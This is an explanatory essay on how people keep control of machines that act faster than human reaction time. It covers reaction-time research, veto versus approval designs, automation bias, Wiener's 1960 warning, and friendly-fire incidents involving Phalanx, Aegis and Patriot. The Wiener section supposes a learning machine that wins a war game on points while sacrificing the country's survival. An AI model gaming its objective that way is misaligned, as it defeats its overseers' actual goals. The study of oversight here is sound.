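# Human control over machines that act faster than people can react

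## Human reaction time, machine speed and the ways a person can keep control

Some machines sense, decide and act before a person can notice that anything has happened. Examples include ship defence guns, trading programs, automatic brakes and software that blocks network attacks. People built these machines for speed, which would be lost if a person had to approve each action. Militaries, stock exchanges, carmakers and network defenders therefore keep human control in other ways, by setting limits before the machine runs, keeping the power to stop it, or using another fast machine that a person directs.

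The shift from operating machines directly to supervising them began long before computers. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces it from the steam engine, which an operator worked through valves and switches, to the airliner autopilot, for which the pilot sets parameters and boundaries and leaves the execution to the machine. How much a person can still do in such a role depends largely on how quickly the person and the machine act and how much time the event allows.

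### How long people take

Reaction time is the time between a signal and the start of a person's response. It is shortest when the person expects one known signal and has one response ready, so only the timing is uncertain. Psychologists call this simple reaction time. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (2015), Woods, Wyma and colleagues measured it in 1,469 New Zealand adults aged 18 to 65. Each participant watched a screen in a quiet room and pressed a mouse button whenever a high-contrast bull's-eye appeared, which happened 120 times at intervals of 1 to 1.8 seconds. The mean reaction time was 231 milliseconds (thousandths of a second), or 213 after subtracting the delays of the monitor and mouse. The researchers estimated that detecting the target took about 131 milliseconds and producing the movement took most of the rest.

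Average reaction time differs little between groups of people. The youngest group averaged 218 milliseconds and the oldest 239 (before the correction for equipment), and neither sex nor education made a difference. Picking only young operators would save about 20 milliseconds.

The conditions were also favourable, because participants knew that a target would come within two seconds and had nothing else to do. Even so, about 3 per cent of their responses were false alarms, and the faster people tended to make more of them. A lookout who has waited four hours for a signal that may never come is unlikely to do as well.

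Reaction time grows when a person must first work out which of several signals has arrived. The British psychologist William Edmund Hick gave the standard account of this choice reaction time in 1952. His apparatus had ten lamps in an irregular circle and ten keys, one under each finger, and it lit a random lamp every five seconds; the task was to press the matching key. Hick was the only participant in his first experiment and practised for some 8,000 trials beforehand, according to Liu, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *How Relevant is Hick's Law for HCI?*, a review for designers of human-computer interfaces. His results fitted the formula now known as Hick's law:

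T = a + b log₂(n + 1)

Here T is the mean reaction time, n is the number of equally likely signals, and a and b are constants that the experimenter fits to the data. The logarithm counts doublings and is measured in bits. The added 1 accounts for the person's uncertainty about whether any lamp will light. In Hick's task, b was about 200 milliseconds per bit.

If b is 200 milliseconds and a person who expects a single signal reacts in 213, then a must be 13 milliseconds, because the logarithm equals 1 when n = 1. With three possible signals the logarithm is 2 and the person needs 413 milliseconds; with seven it is 3 and the person needs 613. This example is only an illustration because it combines figures from two different experiments, but its results are in roughly the right range. For four choices the formula gives 477 milliseconds, while *Age-related slowing of response selection and production*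 cites three studies with averages of about 518, 556 and 728. Participants' mean ages in those studies were between 40 and 56, and differences in computer equipment may account for part of the spread.

Practice reduces the time that extra choices add to a person's reaction. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which two months of training cut the time added by each bit of information from 73 to 23 milliseconds, and another in which a person with six months of practice chose among ten signals as quickly as between two. A natural link between signal and response has a similar effect. When the signal is a vibration under the finger that must press, extra alternatives add almost no time. Drills and good controls can therefore remove much of the time that choosing adds, but not the time needed to detect a signal and move a finger.

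Hick's law assumes a fixed list of signals, each with an assigned response. Liu and colleagues consider it unclear how well the law holds for tasks that demand a lot of decision making. In an unfamiliar situation, the list does not exist yet. The person has to find out what is happening, think of explanations, look for evidence that distinguishes between them, and compare what each possible action would cause. These steps mostly happen one after another, and some take seconds on their own. Someone who reads four words a second needs ten seconds to read a forty-word warning, and more time to judge whether it is true.

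*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, by van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues at the Dutch institute TNO (2023), describes a case from Afghanistan that shows how much such a judgment differs from pressing a key. Taliban fighters are firing at American soldiers from the roof of a small apartment building, and nobody knows whether there are civilians inside. The soldiers can destroy the building, go in after the fighters, or withdraw. Each option changes the danger to the soldiers, any civilians and the enemy, and the soldiers could easily take minutes to decide if they had the time.

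The table compares human times with those of ordinary machines. Two of the four machine times come from the desktop equipment that Woods and colleagues had to calibrate for their experiment.

| Event | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Person: nerve signal travels one metre | about 17 milliseconds | Arithmetic, from the speed of 60 metres a second in Liu and colleagues |
| Person: presses a button at an expected flash | 213 milliseconds | Woods and colleagues |
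| Person: chooses among four responses | about 518 to 728 milliseconds | *Age-related slowing of response selection and production* |
| Person: reads a forty-word warning | 10 seconds | Arithmetic, at four words a second |
| Machine: monitor shows an image after the command | 11 milliseconds | Woods and colleagues |
| Machine: computer registers a click of a gaming mouse | 6.8 milliseconds | Woods and colleagues |
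| Machine: radio signal covers 300 kilometres | 1 millisecond | Arithmetic, from the speed of light |
| Machine: one-gigahertz processor completes one cycle | a billionth of a second | Definition of the gigahertz |

In the time a person takes to make the simplest possible response, the processor in the last row completes 213 million cycles. A complete machine is slower than its processor because its sensors may need several readings and its mechanical parts have to move.

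### The time budget

Whether a person is fast enough depends on the event. The time budget is the time between first detecting an event and the last moment at which a response still helps. For something that approaches at a steady speed, it follows from three quantities:

time budget = (detection range − shortest range at which a response still works) ÷ closing speed

Suppose a radar detects an object 2,000 metres away, closing at 100 metres a second, and the defender must deal with it before it comes within 500 metres. The defender has 1,500 ÷ 100, or 15 seconds. If the object is twice as fast, the defender has 7.5 seconds. Doubling the radar's range gives 35 seconds against the original object, which is more than double, because the last 500 metres are unusable in both cases. Missiles that fly fast and low reduce the available time in two ways, because flying low shortens the detection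 range and flying fast raises the closing speed.

A person can control a single act only if sensing, understanding, deciding and acting all fit within the time available. In the 15-second case, the radar might need 3 seconds to confirm the track, the operator 6 seconds to read and understand the display and 4 more to decide, and the defending system 3 seconds to respond. The total is 16 seconds, so the response comes too late even though nobody was slow. If the operator is far away, the communication link adds its delay twice, once for the picture and once for the command.

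A designer has to plan for slow responses, because averages are a poor guide to whether the steps will fit. If the average response takes exactly as long as the budget allows, roughly half of all responses will be late. Even in the button-pressing task of Woods and colleagues, one person's times varied from trial to trial by about 17 per cent of the mean, and judgments surely vary more than button presses.

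When a trading program malfunctions or an intruder enters a network, people have to respond before the damage spreads beyond repair, and often nobody knows beforehand how long that will take. In a system that drifts out of balance by itself, such as an unstable aircraft, each moment of delay also makes the correction needed larger.

### One decision too slow, or too many decisions

Latency is the delay between an event and the response to it. Throughput is the number of decisions that a person or machine can handle in a given time. Van Diggelen and colleagues treat the two as separate reasons why militaries want autonomous machines. The tempo may be too high for a remote operator, as in cyber operations or in defence against hypersonic missiles, or the machines may be too numerous, as in a swarm of robots. (They also name a reason that has nothing to do with human speed: terrain or an enemy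 may cut the radio link.)

Suppose an operator needs 20 seconds to handle a case and must finish within 60 seconds of its arrival. With a single case, the operator has 40 seconds to spare. If ten cases arrive together, the operator finishes the third just in time and the other seven late. Adding three operators would solve this, since four people can handle twelve cases in a minute. It would not help with a case that must be finished within 10 seconds, because each operator would still need 20.

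*Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* interprets Hick's law to mean that people gain information at a constant rate, regardless of a task's difficulty. At 200 milliseconds per bit, that rate is five bits a second. Simplifying a choice would then shorten the time it takes without raising the rate.

Designers can reduce people's workload by sending them only the doubtful cases. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which the machine proposes a set of answers that has a guaranteed minimum probability of including the right one. The machine goes ahead alone if the set holds one answer, and a person chooses if it holds several. On certain tasks, people and machine together were more accurate when the person could choose only from the proposed set. The method's weakness is that the machine will get some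 of the single-answer cases wrong, and no person will review them.

Reviewing only a sample is another way to handle more output than people can check. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months. The tutors reviewed chat logs between 159 students and an AI learning assistant and had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The workload was manageable, but the tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their comments made any difference. A redesigned interface did not remove that doubt. The study covered only eight tutors on one course, but nothing in their task was urgent, so the machine's speed cannot have caused their difficulties.

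### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers use the image of a loop to describe a person's role in an automated system. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts and no person can intervene in time.

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) find the image vague and replace it with a causal question, which is whether there would be a decision if the person contributed nothing. If not, the person is a gate. If the machine would go ahead anyway, the person is a switch, able to redirect the process but not necessary for it. On a well-known scale of automation levels, this line falls between level 5, where the computer acts if the human approves, and level 6, where the human has a limited time to veto.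 The scale treats that step as one more increment of machine authority, but Baum and Laux hold that it changes the kind of role the human has.

The difference between requiring a person's approval and giving them a veto matters a good deal when the person is slow. If the machine needs approval, it waits, so the gun does not fire or the order does not go out, and any harm comes from inaction. If the person only has a veto, the machine acts before they can stop it. The choice between the two therefore determines which error a late human will cause, and approval suits a weapon near civilians better than it suits a brake in front of a pedestrian.

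The veto window is the time a supervisor has to stop an action. If the window lasts 5 seconds and the judgment takes 10, the supervisor is out of the loop in practice, even if the manual describes them as on the loop. A long interval between a decision and its review does no harm in itself. Baum and Laux count someone who reviews a batch of decisions before their release as a real-time supervisor, because the correction can still arrive before the decisions take effect.

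One machine can combine several of these arrangements. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks the driver to confirm lane changes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency before anyone could object. A person who can adjust how readily the emergency brake triggers has some control over braking in general but none over a particular stop. This is advance control, which means setting beforehand which actions a machine may take, where, when and against what. Baum and Laux count this as control only if somebody can observe how the machine behaves and then revise the limits. They classify a choice that nobody can revisit as ordinary design.

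### Present but not in control

A person at the console may have the formal right to intervene and still have no control. Sterz and colleagues set out four further conditions for oversight to reduce risk. The person must have causal power, meaning that some available action would change the outcome. Pressing a button that does not work, or reporting to an organisation that ignores the reports, is what they call a pseudo-option. The person must also know enough about the situation to recognise the danger and the action that would avert it, have the self-control to stay attentive and carry a decision through, and intend to do the job properly.

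Time affects most of the items on their list, though it is not a separate item. A stop button is useless if the supervisor can reach it only after the event. A person also learns less about a situation in three seconds than in three minutes. Liu and Xu define meaningful human control as including the capacity to make informed choices within adequate time. Van Diggelen and colleagues argue that if a system suddenly hands a difficult situation to someone without the time or information to deal with it, that person was never in control and becomes the scapegoat for a design fault.

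Even with enough time to react, a supervisor may add little because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output and overlook evidence against it. Sterz and colleagues expect this bias especially when the system is highly reliable, which is also when supervisors get the least practice catching errors. In some of the studies they review, operators caught the machine's mistakes; in others, they missed mistakes or overrode correct outputs.

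A supervisor's ability to check a machine depends partly on where their information comes from. A radiologist can form a separate opinion by looking at the mammogram as well as the marks that software has put on it. Baum and Laux contrast this with a surgeon who sees the structures beneath the tissue through an augmented-reality display, and whose judgment therefore depends partly on what the machine shows. Operators of fast machines are often in the surgeon's position, because the track on the screen, its label and the recommended action may all come from the system they are supposed to check. An operator who routinely approves every recommendation is still a gate in the causal sense, but Faas and colleagues think such a gate provides no oversight.

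### Five ways to keep control of a faster machine

When the human steps take longer than the time budget allows, people can still control the machine in five ways. Most real systems combine several of them.

The simplest way for a person to keep control is to slow the machine down. A designer can make it wait for approval, cap the rate at which it acts, or build in a pause for unusual cases. But slowing the machine sacrifices the speed people wanted it for, which may mean losing to an opponent who does not slow down.

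People can also limit in advance what the machine may do. The more precisely they describe this, the less they leave for the machine to decide. Van Diggelen and colleagues illustrate this with three weapons. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that people made before launch. People leave more undecided with a naval mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain kind of ship, or an uncrewed vessel with orders to neutralise whatever it classifies as a threat. Van Diggelen and colleagues see no sharp boundary between a machine that carries out a human decision and one that makes its own. Advance control gives people time to deliberate, but they must decide without knowing the circumstances in which the machine will act.

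Supervision with a veto lets the machine run at full speed and lets the person use what they can see at the moment of action. It requires constant attention, and it fails whenever there is less time to intervene than the supervisor needs to react. Attention is hard to sustain when the machine seldom errs. Sterz and colleagues mention the supervisor of a fleet of autonomous vehicles whose job is so uneventful that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders.

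A fourth option is to direct an intermediary machine, a fast machine that deals with other fast machines on a person's behalf. The person works more slowly, setting its goals, limits and permissions. For example, an air-defence commander can decide which kinds of target a battery may engage and leave the aiming to the battery. However, the person cannot follow the individual exchanges and has to rely on the machine to apply the instructions as intended, including in situations the person did not foresee.

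Finally, people can halt the machine and reverse what it has done. An exchange can suspend trading and cancel trades, and a network administrator can restore files from a backup. To order a halt, a person only needs to recognize that something has gone wrong, not judge each act, and an automatic trigger can detect the problem instead. But a halt does not prevent the harm that occurs before it, and some harm, such as damage from an explosion, cannot be undone.

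Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend that people settle as many of the moral decisions as possible beforehand and keep real-time control for last-minute adjustments to the plan. This is sensible when a person has time to make any adjustment. When there is no time, control depends entirely on the limits set beforehand and on whether the people who set them foresaw the right dangers.

### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

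The argument that a machine can be too fast for people to correct is older than most of the machines it applies to. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, made it in the journal *Science* in May 1960. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) wrote that machines that learn might develop unforeseen strategies "at rates that baffle their programmers". People might be able, in principle, to understand and criticise everything such a machine did, but understanding takes time, so their criticism may come too late, long after the machine has finished its task.

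Wiener drew on the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who makes a broom carry water while his master is away and is about to drown when the master returns. He also imagined a machine that plays war games. If the game's rules for victory did not match what the country wanted, the machine might find a policy that won the game on points but sacrificed the country's survival.

Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, replied in *Science* in September of the same year. He argued that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from rare malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that somebody has not put in (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). In his view, its apparent intentions are the programmer's, either specified in advance or derived from these by rules the programmer supplied. Samuel kept to this position in *Artificial Intelligence*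 (1962), where he called artificial intelligence "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he later described an earlier paper of Wiener's as level-headed on the whole and contrasted it with some of Wiener's later papers, such as the 1960 article.

Samuel's answer is a good response to the fear that machines will acquire wishes of their own, but it doesn't address the argument about time, which applies even if machines have no wishes. A program can follow its instructions exactly and still finish before its author sees that they were wrong. The broom in the fable did what the apprentice had told it to do. If Samuel was right that everything a machine does follows from what people specified beforehand, errors in the specification matter even more, and people have little time to find them once a fast machine is running.

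## Ship defence guns that fire automatically: the Phalanx

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that warships carry as a last defence against anti-ship missiles. It has six barrels and fires 20-millimetre rounds. The gun, its two radars and its computer share one mounting, which needs little from the ship except electricity and cooling water. The US Navy has used the Phalanx since 1980, and by 2007 there were about 900 in 22 navies, according to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*. Sailors call it CIWS ("see-whiz"), short for close-in weapon system, the general name for such short-range defences. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), an article from the navy's weapons laboratory at Dahlgren, gives its purpose as "automated responses that exceed human reaction times".

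### How the gun finds and hits a target

The search radar measures the direction, distance, speed, heading and height of each object around the ship. The computer then applies three tests. The object must be coming closer. It must be heading for the ship, or be able to turn and hit it. Its speed must fall between a lower and an upper limit, which the operator can adjust. These tests cover only how an object moves, and the gun cannot read the coded radio signals by which friendly aircraft identify themselves, so a friendly aircraft on the wrong course can pass every test.

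In automatic control, the gun ranks the first six threats at about 9,100 metres and engages at about 3,600, according to NavWeaps. The mounting turns at up to 115 degrees a second, so a quarter turn takes about one second, including the time to speed up and slow down. A second radar with a narrower, more precise beam then follows the target while the computer waits for the best chance of a hit. Other descriptions put the opening shot nearer 2,000 metres. The Federation of American Scientists lists the gun's range as classified, so these distances are best treated as estimates.

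During firing, the radar tracks both the target and the gun's own rounds, and the computer corrects the aim by the gap between them. Engineers call this closed-loop spotting. Suppose the rounds pass two metres to the left of a missile 1,000 metres away. The error is 2 ÷ 1,000 radians, or about a tenth of a degree, and the gun moves right by that amount. At their initial speed of 1,113 metres a second, the rounds take 0.9 seconds to cover that distance. The gun fires 75 rounds a second, so about 67 are in the air by the time the computer can measure the first miss.

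The computer also assesses whether the target is destroyed, stops firing and moves to the next one. A full magazine of 1,550 rounds lasts about 21 seconds of continuous fire, and reloading can take almost five minutes. A large enough salvo could therefore use up the gun's ammunition even if the gun reacted to every missile in time.

### What the crew controls

Sailors operate the gun from panels, one of them in the ship's combat information centre. They switch it on, choose its mode, block off sectors where it must not fire, and can order it to hold fire. In automatic mode, the computer selects the target, fires and checks the result while a person watches. This is called having a human on the loop. In manual mode, the computer does the same work up to firing, then recommends firing and waits for the operator. This is called having a human in the loop.

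The current version, Block 1B, also has an infrared camera for use against small boats, helicopters and other slow targets. An operator identifies these on a screen and directs the engagement. A speedboat is slow enough for a person to look at it before firing, so the navy could use a different form of control for such targets on the same gun.

Choosing the mode may be the crew's most important decision, and they can err in either direction. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate USS Stark, apparently without knowing whose ship it was. The crew expected no attack and had left the Phalanx on standby. Both missiles hit, killing 37 sailors. The frigate could also jam a missile's radar or lure it away with chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting strips. But an official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*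 said these were no help against a missile fired from 11 miles: "There's not enough time." A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers that distance in about a minute. Another official said a ship expecting an attack would shoot down the aircraft before it could fire.

### The time between the horizon and the ship

A ship's radar cannot see a low-flying missile until it rises above the horizon. The usual approximation for that distance is:

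d = 4.12 (√h₁ + √h₂)

Here d is the distance in kilometres, h₁ is the height of the radar antenna in metres and h₂ is the height of the missile in metres. The figure 4.12 comes from the size of the Earth and allows for air bending radio waves slightly downwards. For an antenna at 16 metres and a missile at 4 metres, the square roots are 4 and 2, and d is 24.7 kilometres.

The table gives the time to impact from that distance and from several shorter ones. A speed of 300 metres a second is a little below the speed of sound, and 850 is about two and a half times it. The Phalanx distances come from NavWeaps.

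| Distance from the ship | At 300 metres a second | At 850 metres a second |
|---|---|---|
| 24.7 km: the missile clears the horizon | 82 seconds | 29 seconds |
| 9.1 km: the Phalanx ranks its targets | 30 seconds | 11 seconds |
| 3.6 km: the Phalanx engages | 12 seconds | 4.2 seconds |
| 1.85 km: one nautical mile | 6.2 seconds | 2.2 seconds |
| 1.49 km: maximum effective range | 5 seconds | 1.8 seconds |

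If the whole response takes 16 seconds, including 10 for an operator to understand the display and decide, 66 seconds remain before the slower missile hits and 13 before the faster one does. An interceptor must still fly out to meet the missile in that time. If the operator spends another 20 seconds asking a nearby ship whether the object is friendly, 46 seconds remain in the slower case, but the faster missile hits before those 20 seconds are up.

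Raising the antenna from 16 to 25 metres adds only about 4 kilometres of detection range, which gives 14 more seconds of warning against the slower missile and 5 against the faster. The missile's height makes a larger difference. An Iraqi Silkworm missile in 1991 flew at 605 knots (311 metres a second) and an altitude of 375 feet, according to Fandom's wiki article *USS Jarrett (FFG-33)*. A 16-metre antenna could in principle detect it from 60 kilometres away, more than three minutes before impact.

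In the last nautical mile, an operator does not have the 10 seconds needed to understand the situation and decide whether to fire. The operator could still press a button when the computer recommends fire, which takes less than a second, but would have no time to check the recommendation. Manual mode at this range would therefore delay firing and add almost no human judgment.

The gun must also start firing early. Even if its rounds didn't slow down, they would need 1.3 seconds to travel 1,490 metres. To hit a missile at that distance, the gun has to open fire when the slower missile is about 1,890 metres away, or the faster one about 2,630. Waiting for a closer shot is dangerous because the wreckage can still reach the ship. During an exercise in 1983, a Phalanx on USS Antrim hit a target drone at close range, and the debris bounced off the sea into the ship and killed a civilian instructor.

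### USS Gravely and later combat

On 30 January 2024 a missile fired by the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement in Yemen, came within a nautical mile of the American destroyer USS Gravely in the Red Sea. A senior defence official confirmed to Navy Times that the ship's Phalanx shot it down. Officials had told CNN that destroyers usually stopped such missiles at eight miles or more, according to The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*. At 300 metres a second, a missile eight miles away would reach the ship in about 43 seconds, and one a nautical mile away in about 6.

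The official would not tell Navy Times why the ship had to rely on the Phalanx, and another declined to tell The War Zone how the ship shot down the missile. Jan van Tol, a retired navy captain, suggested that the missile may have flown too low for the crew to see it early, and that the ship might have tried its larger gun first and missed. Neither report says which mode the Phalanx was in. The short time makes automatic mode likely but not certain, because an operator already watching the track could have pressed the button in time.

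Reports of later fighting give even less detail. On 7 May 2026, Iranian missiles, drones and fast boats attacked three American destroyers in the Strait of Hormuz. Officials quoted in CBS News' *U.S. strikes 2 Iranian ports as American warships come under fire* said the ships used their close-in weapon systems, five-inch guns and machine guns over several hours. They did not say what the Phalanxes fired at or in what mode. If the targets were boats, operators probably directed the fire. The official statement from CENTCOM (2026), the American command for the Middle East, names no weapons. *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* (Bahtic, 2026) reports that USS Spruance destroyed twelve drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles during its deployment, but does not name the weapons either.

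### The same idea at longer range: Aegis

Aegis is the combat system that connects the radars, computers and weapons of American destroyers and cruisers. Its crew can require a person's approval for each launch, or let the system fire by itself at objects that match rules entered beforehand, such as limits on speed, height and direction. In the automatic setting, people control the firing in advance through these rules, as they do with the Phalanx. But Aegis directs long-range missiles as well as guns, so its rules cover a much larger area, and more of the aircraft inside it are likely to be friendly or civilian.

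Longer range can also give people time to investigate. In June 2025, several unidentified drones circled the destroyer USS Thomas Hudner at 7,500 feet off Israel, according to Naval News' *Suicide Drones Closed Within a Mile of U.S. Destroyer Defending Israel*. When one descended and accelerated towards the ship, the crew manoeuvred to see what it would do before treating it as hostile. A missile destroyed it less than a mile away, revealing a second drone close behind that was too near for the ship's missiles. Naval News writes that the combat system "decided" to use the five-inch gun, which hit the drone a few hundred feet from the ship with its third shot. The report does not make clear whether a sailor approved that shot.

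Human approval has not always prevented mistakes. In 1988 the captain of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes ordered a missile launch that shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to the investigation described in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident*, the airliner was flying level in a commercial corridor, but the crew apparently misread the Aegis display and concluded that a fighter was diving at them. The crew had just been in a clash at sea, and they overlooked evidence that contradicted their first impression.

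### Accidents with the Phalanx

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the frigate USS Jarrett was escorting the battleship USS Missouri off Kuwait. Missouri launched chaff to mislead an incoming missile. Jarrett's Phalanx, in automatic mode, fired a short burst at the chaff, and about four rounds hit Missouri, two to three miles away. One went through a guest cabin, but nobody was hurt.

Accounts differ on when and why this happened. GulfLINK's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, the Pentagon's own account, says the Phalanx malfunctioned during an attack in which the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down an Iraqi Silkworm missile. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places the incident that afternoon, after Gloucester had left, when another British ship mistook smoke from a burning oil well for a missile launch.

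Chaff drifts slowly, so the gun's lower speed limit should have excluded it. Either that test failed or the settings let the chaff through. The tests described above concern the target's movement relative to the gun's own ship, and none covers what lies behind the target. A blocked sector could have protected Missouri, but only if the crew had kept updating it as the two ships moved.

The Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6E attack aircraft on 4 June 1996, during an exercise west of Hawaii. The aircraft was towing a target for the ship's Phalanx, but the gun hit the aircraft instead. The aircraft was flying at 700 feet and 340 knots, with the target 5.5 to 6 kilometres behind, according to Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173*, an entry based on unofficial sources. Both crew members ejected, and the destroyer rescued them. The pilot's wife told the Associated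 Press that the rounds had struck the centre of the plane and missed the cockpit (Los Angeles Times, 1996).

Japanese investigators blamed the gunnery officer and the captain, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996). The officer ordered the gun to fire before anyone had contacted the plane to confirm its position. At 340 knots the target was more than 30 seconds behind the plane, so a short wait would have let the plane get clear. The exercise depended on people to decide when to release the gun. The officer released it too early, and the gun could not distinguish the plane from its target.

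In another exercise, in 1989, a Phalanx on USS El Paso hit a drone, then fired again as the drone fell towards the sea. Rounds struck the bridge of USS Iwo Jima, killing an officer and injuring a petty officer.

### When the sea or air is crowded

People often call weapons like the Phalanx uncontroversial because they act over a small area, against objects rather than people, with a crew nearby that can switch them off. American policy on autonomous weapons makes an exception for such time-critical defence. The argument is strong for a lone warship in open water with a missile coming at it, because a late human decision would protect nobody and the gun is unlikely to hit anything else.

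The danger area is larger than the area the gun defends, though. NavWeaps lists a maximum effective range of 1,490 metres, but the rounds can travel 5,500. Circles with those radii cover 7 and 95 square kilometres. Missouri was hit even though it was outside the smaller circle. When the US Army adapted the Phalanx to defend bases in Iraq against rockets and mortars, it replaced the solid tungsten rounds with explosive ones that destroy themselves in flight, to reduce the risk to civilians and friendly troops.

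In crowded air, the distinction between objects and people is the first to fail, because an aircraft carrying people is also a fast object that may approach the ship. Raising the gun's minimum target speed to 200 metres a second would stop it from firing at an A-6 flying at 340 knots (175 metres a second), but also at slow attack drones. The gun could still fire at a fighter flying as fast as a cruise missile. The problem also affects land-based weapons such as the Patriot missile system, which shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

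The power to switch a weapon off is also useful only if somebody recognises the error. In December 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two fighters from its own carrier group over the Red Sea, destroying one and narrowly missing the other. Somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes the investigation's finding that the battle watch captain, the officer supervising the engagement, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report. U.S. Fleet Forces Command attributed the misidentification partly to a lack of cohesion across the carrier group. The crew did not use their power to stop even after a radio warning. A supervisor facing a missile in its last mile has only a few seconds and receives no such warning.

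## Patriot missile batteries and the friendly aircraft they shot down in 2003

The Patriot is an American ground-based system that defends troops and bases against aircraft and missiles. A battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where soldiers watch the screens. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries fired at all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. But Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing all three people aboard.

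In both cases soldiers could have prevented the launch, and they had more time to do so than the few seconds available to someone supervising a Phalanx.

### How a battery classified what its radar saw

The Patriot's computer sorts objects mainly by how they fly, but also by whether they answer an identification signal. Under this system, called identification friend or foe (IFF), a ground station or aircraft sends a radio signal and a device on a friendly aircraft replies with a code. Coalition aircraft over Iraq used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and an encrypted one, Mode 4. A friendly aircraft whose device has failed sends no reply, just like an enemy missile.

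The computer classifies the object, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile, and shows the operators a symbol for that category. One category is the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals and therefore threatens the battery itself.

In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot battery fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator can also abort a missile in flight, according to John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017). Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years.

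Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once people gave Safeguard permission to start, its computer controlled most of the fighting. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and mistakes are more likely. When the army introduced Patriot in 1984, crews were advised not to use automatic mode.

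In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because the engagements were too complex and too short for a person to take part in each step. The army came home confident in the mode and kept relying on it. Hawley thinks its main flaw was that it gave operators few points at which to influence the computer's choices.

### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It was following the published speeds and heights for returning aircraft and had just begun to descend. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry and describes what happened at the Patriot battery.

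The crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared indicating an anti-radiation missile heading directly towards them. The battery sent the object an IFF signal and received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. The track met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile and the rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, so they launched. The Patriot missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

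The Patriot crew knew little beyond what their screen showed. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the airspace. They also had no Mode 1 IFF codes. Aboard the Tornado, the navigator had checked the IFF switches at the right times, but the IFF system had a fault that the cockpit did not indicate.

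The British summary does not specify which mode the battery was in. It describes the crew launching the missile, which suggests that a person approved the shot, although Hawley blames both shootdowns on the army's reliance on automatic mode. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense".

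### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a further check before any launch. They had batteries put their launchers on standby but left the computers in automatic mode. A battery could still pick a target, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This in effect replaced the veto with a requirement for approval, though the approval applied to the launcher rather than to a particular target.

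On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, who coordinated several batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement. The director either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired.

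As the interceptor approached its supposed target, its seeker, which was searching for a missile, detected an F/A-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. Two Patriot missiles hit his plane and killed him instantly, according to The Register (2004).

Neither Hawley nor the Defense Science Board's public summary gives the number of seconds between the false track, the order and the launch. The army's inquiry concluded that there had been enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch, and recommended a reprimand for the director. Hawley considers this conclusion hindsight, since the crews did what the army had trained them to do, and he doubts that the launch crew knew for certain they had engaged an F/A-18.

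### What caused the two errors

The Tornado met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile because they were broad enough to cover the many types in the world, although Iraq was known to pose a much narrower threat. The British board thought the criteria should have been tighter. Tighter criteria would not have saved the F/A-18, because in that case the computer reported a missile where there was nothing, rather than misidentifying the aircraft.

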